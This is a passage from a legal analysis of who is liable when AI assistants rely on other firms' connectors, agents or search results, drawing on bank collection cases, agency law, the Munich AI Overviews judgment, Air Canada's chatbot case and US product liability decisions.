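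If she wins in a state with joint and several liability, she can collect all her damages from the maker. In a state where each defendant owes only its own share, she would collect 23% of her damages from the maker if a jury gave it the same share of responsibility that the Dallas jury gave C.H. Robinson.

The family would gain much less from the complaints. Section 411 covers only physical harm, which excludes the stolen 3,000 euros, and it covers the recordings only if the court treats lost data as damaged property. A court willing to go beyond section 411 would still have to decide whether complaints about doors had warned the maker that card details were at risk. They had if the supplier's failing was releasing updates without testing them, since the same update exposed the cards, but not if it was only writing bad code for doors.

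## Banks that passed cheques to other banks: agents that appoint agents

On the fourth route to the garage door, the assistant called another firm's agent, and that agent chose the connector. The assistant maker may never have heard of the supplier. Bank customers in nineteenth-century America had a similar problem when they gave their bank a cheque or note payable by someone in another town. The bank had no office there, so it sent the paper to a second bank, which sometimes mishandled it or never passed on the money. Courts disagreed about whether the first bank had to compensate the customer.

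These customers had dealt directly with the first bank and had lost money rather than suffered an injury. The cases therefore matter mainly for the family whose 3,000 euros were stolen, and much less for the neighbour.

### Eleven drafts on a tea tray company

The best-known decision against the first bank is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Exchange National Bank of Pittsburgh v. Third National Bank of New York* (1884), which concerned eleven drafts. A draft is a written order to pay a sum on a certain date. The person it is addressed to becomes bound to pay only by signing it, which lawyers call *accepting* it.

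Between June and September 1875, a firm called Rogers & Burchfield drew the drafts on "Walter M. Conger, Sec'y Newark Tea Tray Co." The Pittsburgh bank bought them, believing that the company would pay, and sent them to the New York bank for collection. The New York bank sent them on to a bank in Newark. Conger told the Newark bank that he would not sign for the company, so it let him sign in his own name. Nobody told the Pittsburgh bank until October. Rogers & Burchfield had good credit when the bank bought the drafts, but by October they were insolvent, and nobody ever paid. If the Pittsburgh bank had known at once that the company had refused, it could have claimed against Rogers & Burchfield straight away.

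The New York bank argued that it had chosen a competent bank in Newark and owed nothing more. Justice Blatchford, writing for the court, held it liable for the Newark bank's negligence. He ordered a new trial because the lower court had not established how much the Pittsburgh bank had lost.

### The New York rule and the Massachusetts rule

Courts in Massachusetts and seven other states would have accepted the New York bank's argument. Under the *Massachusetts rule*, the first bank was liable only for its own carelessness, for instance in choosing or instructing the second bank. These courts reasoned that a bank's own staff could not collect money in a distant town, so a customer who asked for such a collection implicitly authorised the bank to employ another bank and took the risk that that bank would be careless. The courts also thought that a bank earned too little from collections to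 imply that it had guaranteed another firm's work.

Blatchford adopted the *New York rule*, which courts in five states and in England already followed. Under this rule, the first bank was liable for the second bank's carelessness as well as its own. Blatchford's main reason was that the New York bank had agreed "to do the thing, and not merely to procure it to be done". Everyone knew the bank would need help in Newark, but he did not think that changed the promise. If it did, no contractor would be liable for a subcontractor in any trade where subcontracting is obviously necessary. He also rejected the point about low earnings, because the bank profited from the customer's business as a whole.

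Blatchford also worried that the Pittsburgh bank might have nobody else to sue. An earlier Supreme Court decision suggested that the Newark bank was the agent of the New York bank alone, and so not directly liable to the Pittsburgh bank.

The New York rule could be harsh on the first bank. In the Minnesota case *Streissguth v. National German-American Bank*, the second bank collected on a draft and never handed over the money. The first bank had chosen the second with ordinary care. The usual collection charge was only 52 cents, and the second bank kept it. The first bank still had to pay the customer the full amount of the draft with interest, whereas under the Massachusetts rule it would have owed nothing.

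The rule also covered longer chains. Blatchford cited a House of Lords case about bankers in Edinburgh who had to collect a bill in Calcutta. They sent it to their correspondent in London, who sent it to a firm in Calcutta, which received the money and then failed. The Edinburgh bankers had to pay their customer, although they had chosen only the London correspondent.

*Power v. First Nat. Bank*, an 1887 decision, describes a third group of cases, in which courts compromised by distinguishing between debtors in the bank's own town and debtors at a distance. Blatchford saw no reason for distance to matter, but he accepted an earlier ruling in favour of bankers in Natchez, Mississippi, who had given two unpaid notes to a notary. The notary knew that the debtor lived 12 or 15 miles away, but asked for him only at three public places in town. The bankers were not liable because the notary was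 a public officer whose duties were set by statute.

Both rules applied only where the bank and the customer had not agreed otherwise. Blatchford wrote that a bank could accept a draft just to pass it on, and would then be responsible only for acting in good faith and choosing the next bank with care. So the courts disagreed about what a bank promised when the two sides had not discussed who would answer for the next bank's mistakes.

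### How the Uniform Commercial Code settled it for banks

The Supreme Court's decision bound only federal courts, so the states kept their own rules until they enacted the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for commercial transactions. Under section 4-202, a bank that passes a cheque on is not liable for the next bank's carelessness, dishonesty or insolvency. *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 4-202* dates from 1963, and Hawaii's *HRS §490:4-202* from 1965. New York itself no longer applies the New York rule to banks, as *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-202* shows.

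Each bank must still take ordinary care itself. The Code's official comment calls this the Massachusetts rule and states that the duty covers choosing and instructing the next bank.

The Code also addresses Blatchford's worry. Under section 4-201, every bank in the chain is normally an agent or subagent of the cheque's owner, so a customer who can't sue the first bank has a better chance against the careless one. Banks are also regulated and easy to find. The Massachusetts rule is therefore much less of a hardship for a bank customer than it would be for the family, whose connector supplier has hardly any money. The Code's rule covers the collection of cheques and similar paper, not tasks that one AI agent hands to another.

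### Subagents and introductions

For agents in general, American law is closer to the New York rule. A legal *agent* is a person or firm that agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Section 3.15 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law, defines a *subagent* as someone an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The agent needs the principal's authority to appoint a subagent, but that authority can be implied.

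By definition, an agent is responsible for its subagent, so the dispute is usually about whether the second firm was a subagent at all. Suppose the owner of a holiday flat asks a managing agent to sell it. If the managing agent takes on the sale and has a local estate agent carry it out for a share of the commission, the estate agent is a subagent, and the managing agent is responsible for its mistakes. If the managing agent only passes on the estate agent's name and the owner signs a contract with that firm, she has hired a second agent of her own, and the managing agent is responsible at most for a careless recommendation.

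The owner might also authorise the managing agent to sign that contract in her name. The estate agent would again be her own agent, even though she never spoke to the firm. This possibility matters most for AI assistants, because an assistant can accept another firm's terms on a user's behalf in a second, and the user may not notice.

### Whether software can appoint anyone

The word "agent" is misleading here because an AI agent is a program, and a legal agent has to be able to consent. Gabison and Xian doubt that current AI agents can. A comment in the Restatement (Third) goes further, treating a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it and ruling out programs as agents or principals. The same objection applies to Yao's comparison between an AI agent and an independent contractor. On this view, only the assistant maker, the user and the firm behind the second AI agent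 can be agents or principals. When one program calls another, a court has to decide which of these people or firms made the appointment.

Treating the assistant as an instrument doesn't settle who appointed the second firm, because two parties use the assistant at once. The family uses it to run the house, and the maker uses it to provide a service, often on its own servers and with its own list of agents that the assistant can call. If the assistant is the family's instrument, the family appointed the second firm, much as if the parent had telephoned it, but if the assistant is the maker's instrument, the maker appointed the firm.

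The maker might also deny that it is the family's agent. A firm that sells satnavs does not act on behalf of drivers, but one that carries out errands on request looks more like an agent. However, the firm may disclaim that role in its terms of use, and if a court accepted the disclaimer, section 3.15 would not apply. The family could still use Blatchford's argument about the promise, which he extended to "all who contract to perform a service".

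### JPMorgan's warning about login details

Banks now face the reverse of this problem, because customers are giving their login details to AI agents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that agents the banks had not vetted were getting into American accounts. Mills explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases the customer had handed over a username and password, which breaches the bank's terms of service.

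JPMorgan Chase blocks such agents when it detects them. On an earnings call on 13 October 2026, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that letting in just any outside agent was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). A spokesperson told Hong that the bank does support data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, which connect accounts to other firms' software.

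Dimon also warned that customers who authorise an outside agent to use their accounts must answer for that decision, according to *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026) relays a post on X with a weaker version, in which responsibility for misuse "could shift". Neither report makes clear which losses he meant.

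Bank of America emailed its customers a similar warning. *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that customers could be responsible for the consequences of voluntarily giving an agent access, subject to consumer protection law. By late November, several major banks were giving such warnings, according to *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026).

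The qualification about consumer protection matters because what a bank says in an email or on an earnings call does not change the law. Federal rules limit what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. But a transfer generally counts as authorised if it was made by someone the customer gave the login to, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. These rules give Dimon's warning some support when an agent misuses its access, but less when a stranger steals the login from the agent's maker.

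The warning also concerns only the bank and its customer. A customer who has to bear the loss may still have a claim against the assistant maker. 财联社 points out that no federal law comprehensively divides responsibility between developers, the firms that deploy agents and users. The same report quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling a congressional committee in September that AI labs should not have immunity.

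A customer who gives one assistant a password has not obviously authorised it to share that password with another firm's agent. Meta is developing a standard called Poppy with Sierra, an AI customer service company. It covers how a personal agent identifies itself and gets the customer's permission, according to Sierra's description, quoted by Hong. A record of that permission could help a court decide who appointed whom. The broker Charles Schwab plans to limit the possible damage by letting outside AI models read balances through an MCP server but not move money, 财联社 reports.

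### Who appointed the second agent in the garage case?

Suppose the maker has a contract with a home-services firm, and the assistant passes every request about doors to that firm's AI agent. The parent asked the assistant to make sure the garage was shut, and the maker's service took on the job. The family did not choose the second firm or know it existed. The maker's position is close to that of the Pittsburgh bank, so it would probably be responsible to the family for the second firm's carelessness.

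But the careless firm in the example is the connector's supplier, one step further down the chain. The Edinburgh bankers were liable for a firm that far down their own chain. The maker would reply that the firm in Calcutta collected the money itself, while a connector is only a tool and no more an agent than a bank's safe is. The family has a fairly good answer, because the supplier runs the connector and stores the card details on its own servers, so it does part of the work rather than just selling equipment to someone else who does it.

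The result changes if the assistant shows the parent the home-services firm's name and terms, and the parent agrees to use the firm on those terms. The maker has then introduced the family to a new agent, and is liable at most for negligently choosing the firm.

The case is hardest if the family once ticked a box allowing the assistant to engage other firms in the family's name. The maker would then argue that the second firm was the family's own agent. It could cite the Massachusetts courts' point that the customer had authorised the use of someone else. But a bank customer in 1875 knew that a draft on a Newark company had to be presented in Newark, whereas a parent may not know that closing a garage door involves a second firm. The maker's argument would be stronger if the assistant also named each firm it engaged. That should be easy under A2A, since the assistant receives a card describing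 the other agent.

If the second firm and the supplier were both subagents, the family would have a better claim to the 3,000 euros than under most American tort rules, because the collection cases always concerned lost money. The maker could still argue that the thieves caused the loss, and the family would still have to put a value on the recordings. Subagency would not help the neighbour, because she never asked the maker to do anything for her.

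Unlike a maker that had built the connector in, a maker that had to pay the family could try to recover the money from the home-services firm, which chose the supplier and may be able to pay.

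## Google's AI Overviews in Munich: answers built on search results

Search results can also lead to lawsuits when an assistant turns them into a false answer. In Google's AI Overviews, a language model writes an answer from other people's web pages and Google shows it above the usual list of links. In May 2026 a German court had to decide who is responsible when such an answer is false.

### What the overviews claimed about two publishers

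LG München I (2026) is a judgment of the Munich Regional Court dated 28 May 2026 (26 O 869/26). The claimants were a Munich publishing house with 12 imprints and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The publishing house sells its titles through the online shop Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam".

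A search for both terms on 20 January 2026 produced an overview that began with a yes and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the publishers lured customers into subscriptions they had not knowingly taken out, demanded payment from people who had already paid, and often changed names to make themselves hard to trace. A second search six days later also produced a yes, with an added claim about invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never took place. Both overviews also included advice on what to do about the scam.

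Google's model had mixed the publishers up with other firms. The first source it listed, a law firm's warning about a different business, didn't mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers emailed Google to demand that it stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment the overviews had changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious firm.

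The court ordered Google to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach, and to pay 80% of the court costs. It refused two of the publishers' requests. The first was about the claim that they worked with a debt collector. That claim was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The second was about a statement that appeared in neither overview.

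The order was an *interim injunction*, a quick order to stop, and the publishers had not asked for money. German courts can give such an order even if the defendant was not at fault, but damages for a tort normally require intent or carelessness. A publisher that wanted compensation for lost sales would therefore normally have to prove fault, which these two did not have to do.

### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

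German law distinguishes between violating someone's rights directly and only contributing to a violation. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that courts have long treated search engines as contributors, which are liable only once someone has notified them of an obvious violation. Google argued that its overviews deserved the same treatment. It said it was automatically displaying other people's information without adopting it as its own, and that the publishers' complaints had not revealed any obvious violation.

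The Munich court disagreed and held Google directly liable because the overviews went beyond listing or previewing search results. They answered the question with a yes, evaluated the results in new wording, and arranged them under headings that none of the linked pages used. Google was responsible for the result, since it had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court gave even more weight to the claims that appeared in no source, such as the connection with the other firms, because only Google had made them.

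Google then relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court had refused to make search engines check every page in advance, because they have no contact with the authors and because people could not use the internet without search engines. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews, since Google could check an overview against the pages it was based on without contacting anyone, and people could find their way around the internet with the list of links alone.

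The other decision, from 2013, held Google responsible for autocomplete suggestions only after it learns of a possible violation. That reasoning didn't carry over to the overview, which answered a question rather than suggesting part of one. For similar reasons the court refused Google the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to *hosts*, firms that store other people's content. It also pointed out that the publishers would otherwise have had a gap in their protection, because they couldn't sue the linked websites, which had never made the claims, and Google would have had to act only if the falsehood was obvious.

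Finally, Google's lawyers argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article corrects it. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

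The court was willing to consider that the duty to check might begin only when someone complains, but it left the question open because the publishers had complained. The answer affects what firms must do, since good complaint handling could satisfy a duty that begins with a complaint, while an earlier duty would require a reliable model.

### The appeal and the other German courts

Google told Reuters in June that it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). It said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not how overviews work in general. No appeal court seems to have ruled by early December 2026.

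*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a case in which the Aachen Regional Court followed the Munich reasoning. The case concerned AI Mode, the part of Google's search that writes longer answers. A doctor found that AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to him. He told Google the same day, but Google replied that it would not act, and a lawyer's letter did not help. On 24 September the court prohibited the statements and remarked that Google would have discovered the error if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI.

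Vetrugno sees German courts converging from different branches of law. The examples include a Hamburg decision on a chatbot's fabrication and a Hamm appeal court decision on unfair competition, which can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. But the courts do not all describe the technology the same way. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected a perfume maker's trade mark claim over AI summaries that compared its scents with cheap imitations (*LG Berlin II*). According to the extract in Beckmann (2026), the court found that Google did not steer the content of the summaries and only created the technical conditions for presenting what others had written.

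Part of the difference comes from trade mark law, under which liability depends on whether the defendant used the mark in its own commercial communication. The Berlin summaries also reported comparisons that did appear on the web pages. Still, "does not steer the content" is hard to reconcile with the Munich view that only Google can influence the algorithms, and an appeal court may have to choose between them.

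### Errors an assistant adds, repeats or quotes

For borrowed tools, it matters a great deal where the error came from. Suppose someone asks an assistant about a restaurant called Adler, which has passed all its hygiene inspections. The assistant could get this wrong in three ways:

- **It adds the error.** The web page says that a different Adler, in another town, failed an inspection. The assistant says that this one did.
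- **It repeats the error as its own statement.** The web page wrongly says that this Adler failed. The assistant says so too, without mentioning where it got the information.
- **It quotes the error with attribution.** The assistant says that according to a named review site, this Adler failed.

The Munich judgment clearly decides cases where an AI Overview adds a false claim that no source had made. Most of its reasoning concerns such claims, and the gap in protection exists only for them, because if a website had made the claim, the owner of Adler could sue that website.

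The judgment also covers repeated errors, but more briefly. Google said that some of the claims reflected real complaints on review sites, for instance that customers could not open digital content they had paid for. The court accepted that these claims might have come from reviews. It held that Google had nevertheless made them its own, at least because it had reworded them. Google therefore had to show that they were true, and reviews by unknown users were not enough. The words "at least" leave some doubt about whether the same applies to a sentence that an assistant copies exactly. A higher court could also limit the judgment to errors the AI added, which would fit Google's description of the case as narrow.

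The judgment does not decide what happens when an assistant quotes an error with attribution. The link symbols beside individual passages in the overviews did not help Google. But a link beside a sentence is weaker attribution than naming the source in the sentence, because the reader may take the linked sentence as Google's own view and the link as further reading. Attribution also helps the maker only if it is accurate, since an assistant that invents a quotation has added an error of its own.

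Comparing the overview with its sources, the check the Munich judges had in mind, also works much better for errors the overview adds than for errors it repeats. It would have caught the invented connection with other firms immediately, but it would miss a false review that the overview summarised correctly. To avoid repeating errors, an assistant's maker would have to judge which sources are credible, or have the assistant say who is making the claim.

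### Section 230 and rewritten answers

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". It protects a search engine that lists a defamatory page and, unlike German law, continues to protect it after a complaint.

Section 230's protection covers only other people's information. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Business Law Today's *Beyond the Search Bar* (2024) therefore warned that AI search engines might count as content providers and face more liability than older search engines. Courts have developed a similar limit. According to the law firm Finnegan, Section 230 does not protect a platform that "materially contributes" to the content.

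That limit is hard to predict. On the same day in March 2026, one judge decided two cases about fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms and reached different conclusions about Section 230. In one, *Bouck*, the claim that Meta had helped scammers create their ads could proceed. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter (2026), in *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies*, see consequences for firms that give advertisers generative AI tools. An assistant that writes the whole answer contributes more than such a tool, which works from an advertiser's instructions.

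If the assistant adds an error, Section 230 probably offers its maker little protection, because no other content provider supplied the false part. The maker's defense is strongest when the assistant quotes a source accurately and with attribution. The outcome is least certain when the assistant restates a website's error in its own words. The falsehood came from the website, so the maker can argue that rewording it did not contribute to what made the statement unlawful. The Munich court treated rewording as a reason for liability, but an American court could well disagree.

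Attribution would matter less without Section 230. Under ordinary defamation law, a person who repeats a false accusation is generally as liable as the person who first made it, even if they name the source.

### A former FBI operative sues in Illinois

James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois over AI Overviews. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises his allegations, which he has yet to prove. He alleges that in May 2025 Google stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and later that he had murdered three women. His complaint says that the Wikipedia article contained no such thing. If that is right, Google added the error in the first statement and falsely attributed it to Wikipedia.

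Keene says that he complained several times from May 2025 and that Google apologised privately for an "unknown error". He alleges that new false statements continued to appear until late September 2026, including one that called him a drug and gun dealer. Google argued that its overviews were not statements of fact, because they carried a disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes", and that they were only starting points for research. In September 2026 Judge Durkin let part of the case proceed, partly because the two sides disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared. Bot Mutiny does not list Section 230 among Google's defences, so this suit may not settle how the statute applies.

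Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, and Google had not answered it by the following day. The court treats him as a limited public figure, so unlike the German publishers, he has to prove *actual malice*, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. His main evidence of that is his complaints to Google. Notice therefore matters again under American law, but as proof of Google's state of mind rather than as the start of a duty to check.

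In July, a Delaware judge also allowed the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over Google's chatbot Bard to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She relied on ordinary defamation precedents and postponed the new questions about AI. Neither American ruling found Google liable.

### Air Canada's chatbot

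In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the victim was a customer who believed the false text, whereas Keene and the publishers were the subjects of it. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction afterwards. The airline's actual policy did not allow that, and the airline refused to pay.

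Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found this remarkable and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The Munich court later rejected Google's argument about links in much the same way.

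Moffatt's loss of a few hundred dollars was purely economic, but he had the special relationship that such claims need because he was a customer who relied on the airline's information. The decision does not bind other courts. More importantly for assistant makers, the chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, which the airline knew. The maker of an assistant that passes on another firm's prices has a better excuse for getting them wrong, but it could not blame the software any more than Air Canada could.

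### Schneier's case for full responsibility

The security expert Bruce Schneier defends the Munich judgment in his essay *AI and Liability* (2026). Traditionally, he writes, a telephone company was not liable for what callers said, while a newspaper was liable for what it printed. He argues that an AI overview should be treated like a newspaper because it rewrites other people's words and involves editorial discretion. If Google hired people to write its summaries, it would be liable for their mistakes. Schneier thinks excusing the same mistakes when software makes them would reward companies for replacing people with cheaper, less reliable machines.

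The argument is persuasive for errors that AI Overviews add, and reasonably persuasive for errors they repeat, since newspapers also answer for false claims they repeat. It is less helpful for other third-party tools. Schneier calls AI agents the agents of whoever deploys them, but a connector's supplier is a separate firm. If software were treated like people, the contractor rule would therefore apply to an assistant maker, along with an employer's responsibilities.

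Schneier mentions tests that found mistakes in about 10% of overviews. With more than five trillion searches a year, he calculates 16,000 erroneous summaries every second. The true number must be lower, because this assumes that every search produces an overview. He accepts that most errors are harmless, but one overview falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and MacIsaac is suing in Ontario.

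Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) argues that nobody can guarantee that AI answers are always correct. Google could withdraw its overviews from Germany, which would be messy but possible. A chatbot's whole service is its generated answers, with no list of links to fall back on, so some firms might leave any country that adopts the Munich approach. In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, Manic (2026) expects cautious answer services to stop naming businesses they might confuse with others, which would be less visible than a withdrawal. An honest firm with a common name could then lose customers without knowing why.

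Schneier anticipates the objection that companies may be unable to run AI lawyers or doctors profitably if they are responsible for the systems' answers. In that case, he would rather do without them. That seems too hasty for search, where mostly accurate answers with a few harmful errors may still do more good than harm.

The reply exaggerates what the Munich court required, however. Google told the judges that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence. The order covered particular statements that Google had failed to check after a complaint. If later courts limit the duty this way, answer services could probably keep operating under it, especially since the Aachen judges thought that Google's own AI could do the checking.

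A false statement is harder to remove from AI answers than from a website because the model writes a new answer each time. When Google pointed out that the disputed text no longer appeared, the Munich court replied that the algorithms might produce it again. Keene's allegations describe how false statements could recur over 17 months.

### When the assistant says the garage is shut

None of these rulings helps the neighbour or the family in the garage door case, because nothing the assistant said caused their losses.

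The example comes closer to the Munich case if the connector wrongly reports that the door is closed. The assistant tells the parent that the garage is shut, and someone steals the family's bicycles during the night. The assistant has repeated a supplier's error as its own statement. Under the Munich reasoning, the statement is the assistant maker's own because its model wrote it, whether the maker built the connector in or the family typed in the web address.

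The family would still need a different legal basis, since the German rulings protect people's reputations. The natural choice would be a contract claim against the maker or a claim like Moffatt's, since EU product law does not treat information as a product. The family would also have to show that the maker was careless, or that it had promised to do more than pass on what the connector reported. Google could compare its overview with several web pages, but this maker had no second source to check the connector's message against.

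The maker could have the assistant say "your home-control service reports that the door is closed". That would be more accurate, and it would put the case in the category that the Munich judgment leaves open. But a parent on the way to bed would probably take either wording to mean that the door is closed.

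## Ford, Amazon and Character.AI: American product law on other firms' parts and goods

Under the American rules on contractors, careless selection and subagents, a victim has to prove that somebody was careless. Strict product liability removes that requirement. In 1963 the California Supreme Court held in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* that a manufacturer is liable if it sells a product that people will use without inspecting it, and a defect in the product injures someone. The neighbour with the broken wrist would not need to have bought the product. By the time the Florida Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders in 1976, every other state that had faced the question had done so.

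The neighbour would first have to persuade the court that software is a product, which is still disputed. The older cases show how much she would gain if she succeeded.

### A new Ford with faulty brakes

Chester Vandermark bought a new Ford from the dealer Maywood Bell in October 1958. About six weeks later the car pulled to the right on a California freeway and hit a light post, seriously injuring him and his sister. An expert said the brakes had come on by themselves because a piston in the braking system did not slide back far enough when Vandermark released the pedal. Dirt, a wrong-sized part or poor assembly could have caused that, but the crash had damaged the car too badly for anyone to tell which.

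Traynor (1964), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co*, held that strict liability covers defects "regardless of their source", so a manufacturer can't escape it by tracing the defect to a part that another firm supplied. The court rejected Ford's argument that nobody had shown the car was defective when it left Ford's control. Two other dealers had handled the car before Maywood Bell, which had then removed the power steering unit, but Ford couldn't blame its dealers because it had chosen to leave the final inspections and adjustments to them. The court awarded no damages, but it overturned the trial judge's decision to end the case against Ford before the jury could consider it.

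California courts have since applied the rule to distributors. The law firm Severson & Werson describes a case in which Yamaha's American distributor had to answer for a dealer that had allegedly fitted a motorbike's throttle badly.

Four years after *Vandermark*, Traynor refused in *Maloney* to make Ramona Rath strictly liable for her brakes. Rath only drove a car, whereas Ford was in the business of selling them. An assistant maker is also in business, and if it built the connector into its product, its position is much like Ford's. It could not escape liability by blaming the supplier, and its review records would not help it. This gives the neighbour a much stronger claim than the one based on *Maloney*.

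The maker's best reply is that the garage door worked properly when the family got the assistant and the fault came later, with an update, whereas in *Vandermark* the defect was already there when the dealer handed over the car. The neighbour could answer that the maker sells a service that keeps changing, so each update is a new delivery. That seems reasonable for a connector the maker built in, but it stretches a rule that courts designed for goods that leave the factory once.

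*Vandermark* would also help the neighbour prove a defect. Traynor held that the injured pair could rely on circumstantial evidence, particularly since the crash had made direct inspection useless. A supplier can overwrite faulty code within minutes, so it too may be unavailable for inspection. The neighbour might still prove her case by showing that, a day after an update, the door opened on a command to close.

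### A laptop battery sold through Amazon

The jury in *Vandermark* found that the dealer had not been negligent. The California Supreme Court left that verdict in place but held that the dealer could still be strictly liable. Traynor gave three reasons for holding retailers strictly liable: a retailer may be the only firm the victim can reach, it can press the manufacturer to make safer goods, and the two firms can divide the cost between them as they go on doing business. The dealer's contract limited its warranty to replacing parts, but that limit did not affect a claim for injuries.

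In *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020), the California Court of Appeal extended this reasoning to an online marketplace. In August 2016 Angela Bolger paid $12.30 on Amazon for a replacement laptop battery. The listing named the seller as "E-Life", an invented name used by Lenoge, a Hong Kong company. Bolger alleged that the battery exploded a few months later. She was severely burned and spent two weeks in hospital. Lenoge never appeared in court, and delivering the lawsuit to another defendant in China could have taken two to three years.

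Lenoge used a programme in which Amazon stores and ships other firms' goods. Amazon stored the battery in its warehouse, took Bolger's payment, sent the battery in an Amazon box and kept $4.87, about 40% of the price. It let sellers contact customers only through its website. Amazon argued that it only provided a marketplace and had not chosen to offer this battery. The court replied that Amazon had chosen how to set up the whole system, and that all three of Traynor's reasons applied. Section 230 did not protect Amazon, because the claim concerned Amazon's own activities and not the text of the listing. Bolger still had to prove that the battery was defective.

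A year earlier, a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, had decided a very similar case in Amazon's favour. In *Erie Insurance Co. v. Amazon.com* (2019), a customer bought a headlamp from an outside seller that used the same storage and shipping programme, and gave it to friends, whose house was set on fire by its batteries. Applying Maryland law, the court held that a seller is someone who transfers ownership of goods for a price. The outside seller had owned the headlamp, so Amazon was not its seller.

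Amazon had done much the same for both products, so the results differed because of the legal test. The California judges thought strict liability was meant to apply regardless of technicalities such as who held title. Other California judges agreed in a later hoverboard case, which the law firm Horvitz & Levy describes as almost identical. But the *Bolger* judges limited their decision to its facts and expressed no opinion on other websites or even on other sales through Amazon.

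### A connector from a directory

The ownership test in *Erie* fits software badly. A family that adds a connector normally gets permission to use a program on the supplier's server, and nobody transfers ownership. A court that required a transfer of ownership would not hold the assistant maker liable as a seller, but it might then struggle to treat the supplier as a seller either.

Under the California approach, the result would depend on how closely the directory resembles Amazon's programme:

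| Amazon and the battery | An assistant maker and a listed connector |
|---|---|
| stored the battery and shipped it in an Amazon box | usually never holds the code, which runs on the supplier's server |
| took the payment and kept about 40% | may charge nothing and receive nothing |
| allowed an invented seller's name and limited contact with the buyer | can show the supplier's name and have the user accept its terms |
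| could demand safety documents and block sellers | can test connectors and remove them |
| encouraged customers to expect safe products | may label a connector as tested but deny that this was a security audit |

A free connector with a clearly named supplier is very different from the battery Bolger bought through Amazon. The neighbour's claim would be stronger if the assistant's maker sold subscriptions to the connector, took a share of the revenue and had the assistant recommend it.

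Amazon suspended Lenoge the month after Bolger's purchase, because of safety reports about its laptop batteries, and then blocked it permanently. But Amazon could not disable the battery already in Bolger's laptop, and it did not warn her until months after the battery exploded. An assistant maker that learns of a dangerous connector can stop its assistant from calling it in every home at once. Traynor's point about pressing for safer goods therefore applies at least as well to directories as to shops.

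### A connector the user added

If the family typed in the connector's web address, the assistant maker neither assembled the combination nor sold the connector. Its best precedent is the California Supreme Court's *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), in which makers of valves and pumps for warships were not liable for harm from asbestos in other firms' parts. *Bolger* distinguishes that case because the defendants had no involvement with those parts and were not in their chain of distribution. The same is true of an assistant maker whose user found the connector without its help.

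The neighbour could then succeed only by showing a defect in the assistant itself. Sending "open" when the parent had asked it to close the door would be a defect, but in the example the assistant sent the right command. She might argue that a safe assistant would refuse to operate heavy doors through untested connectors, but a court would have to weigh that against users' freedom to connect their own devices.

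### Google as a parts supplier

A firm that supplies only a part can be liable for the finished product as well. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which Florida's courts follow, this happens in two situations:

1. The part itself was defective, and the defect caused the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

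Otherwise, the supplier of a sound part is not liable. A firm that sells standard screws, for example, does not have to study every machine that uses them.

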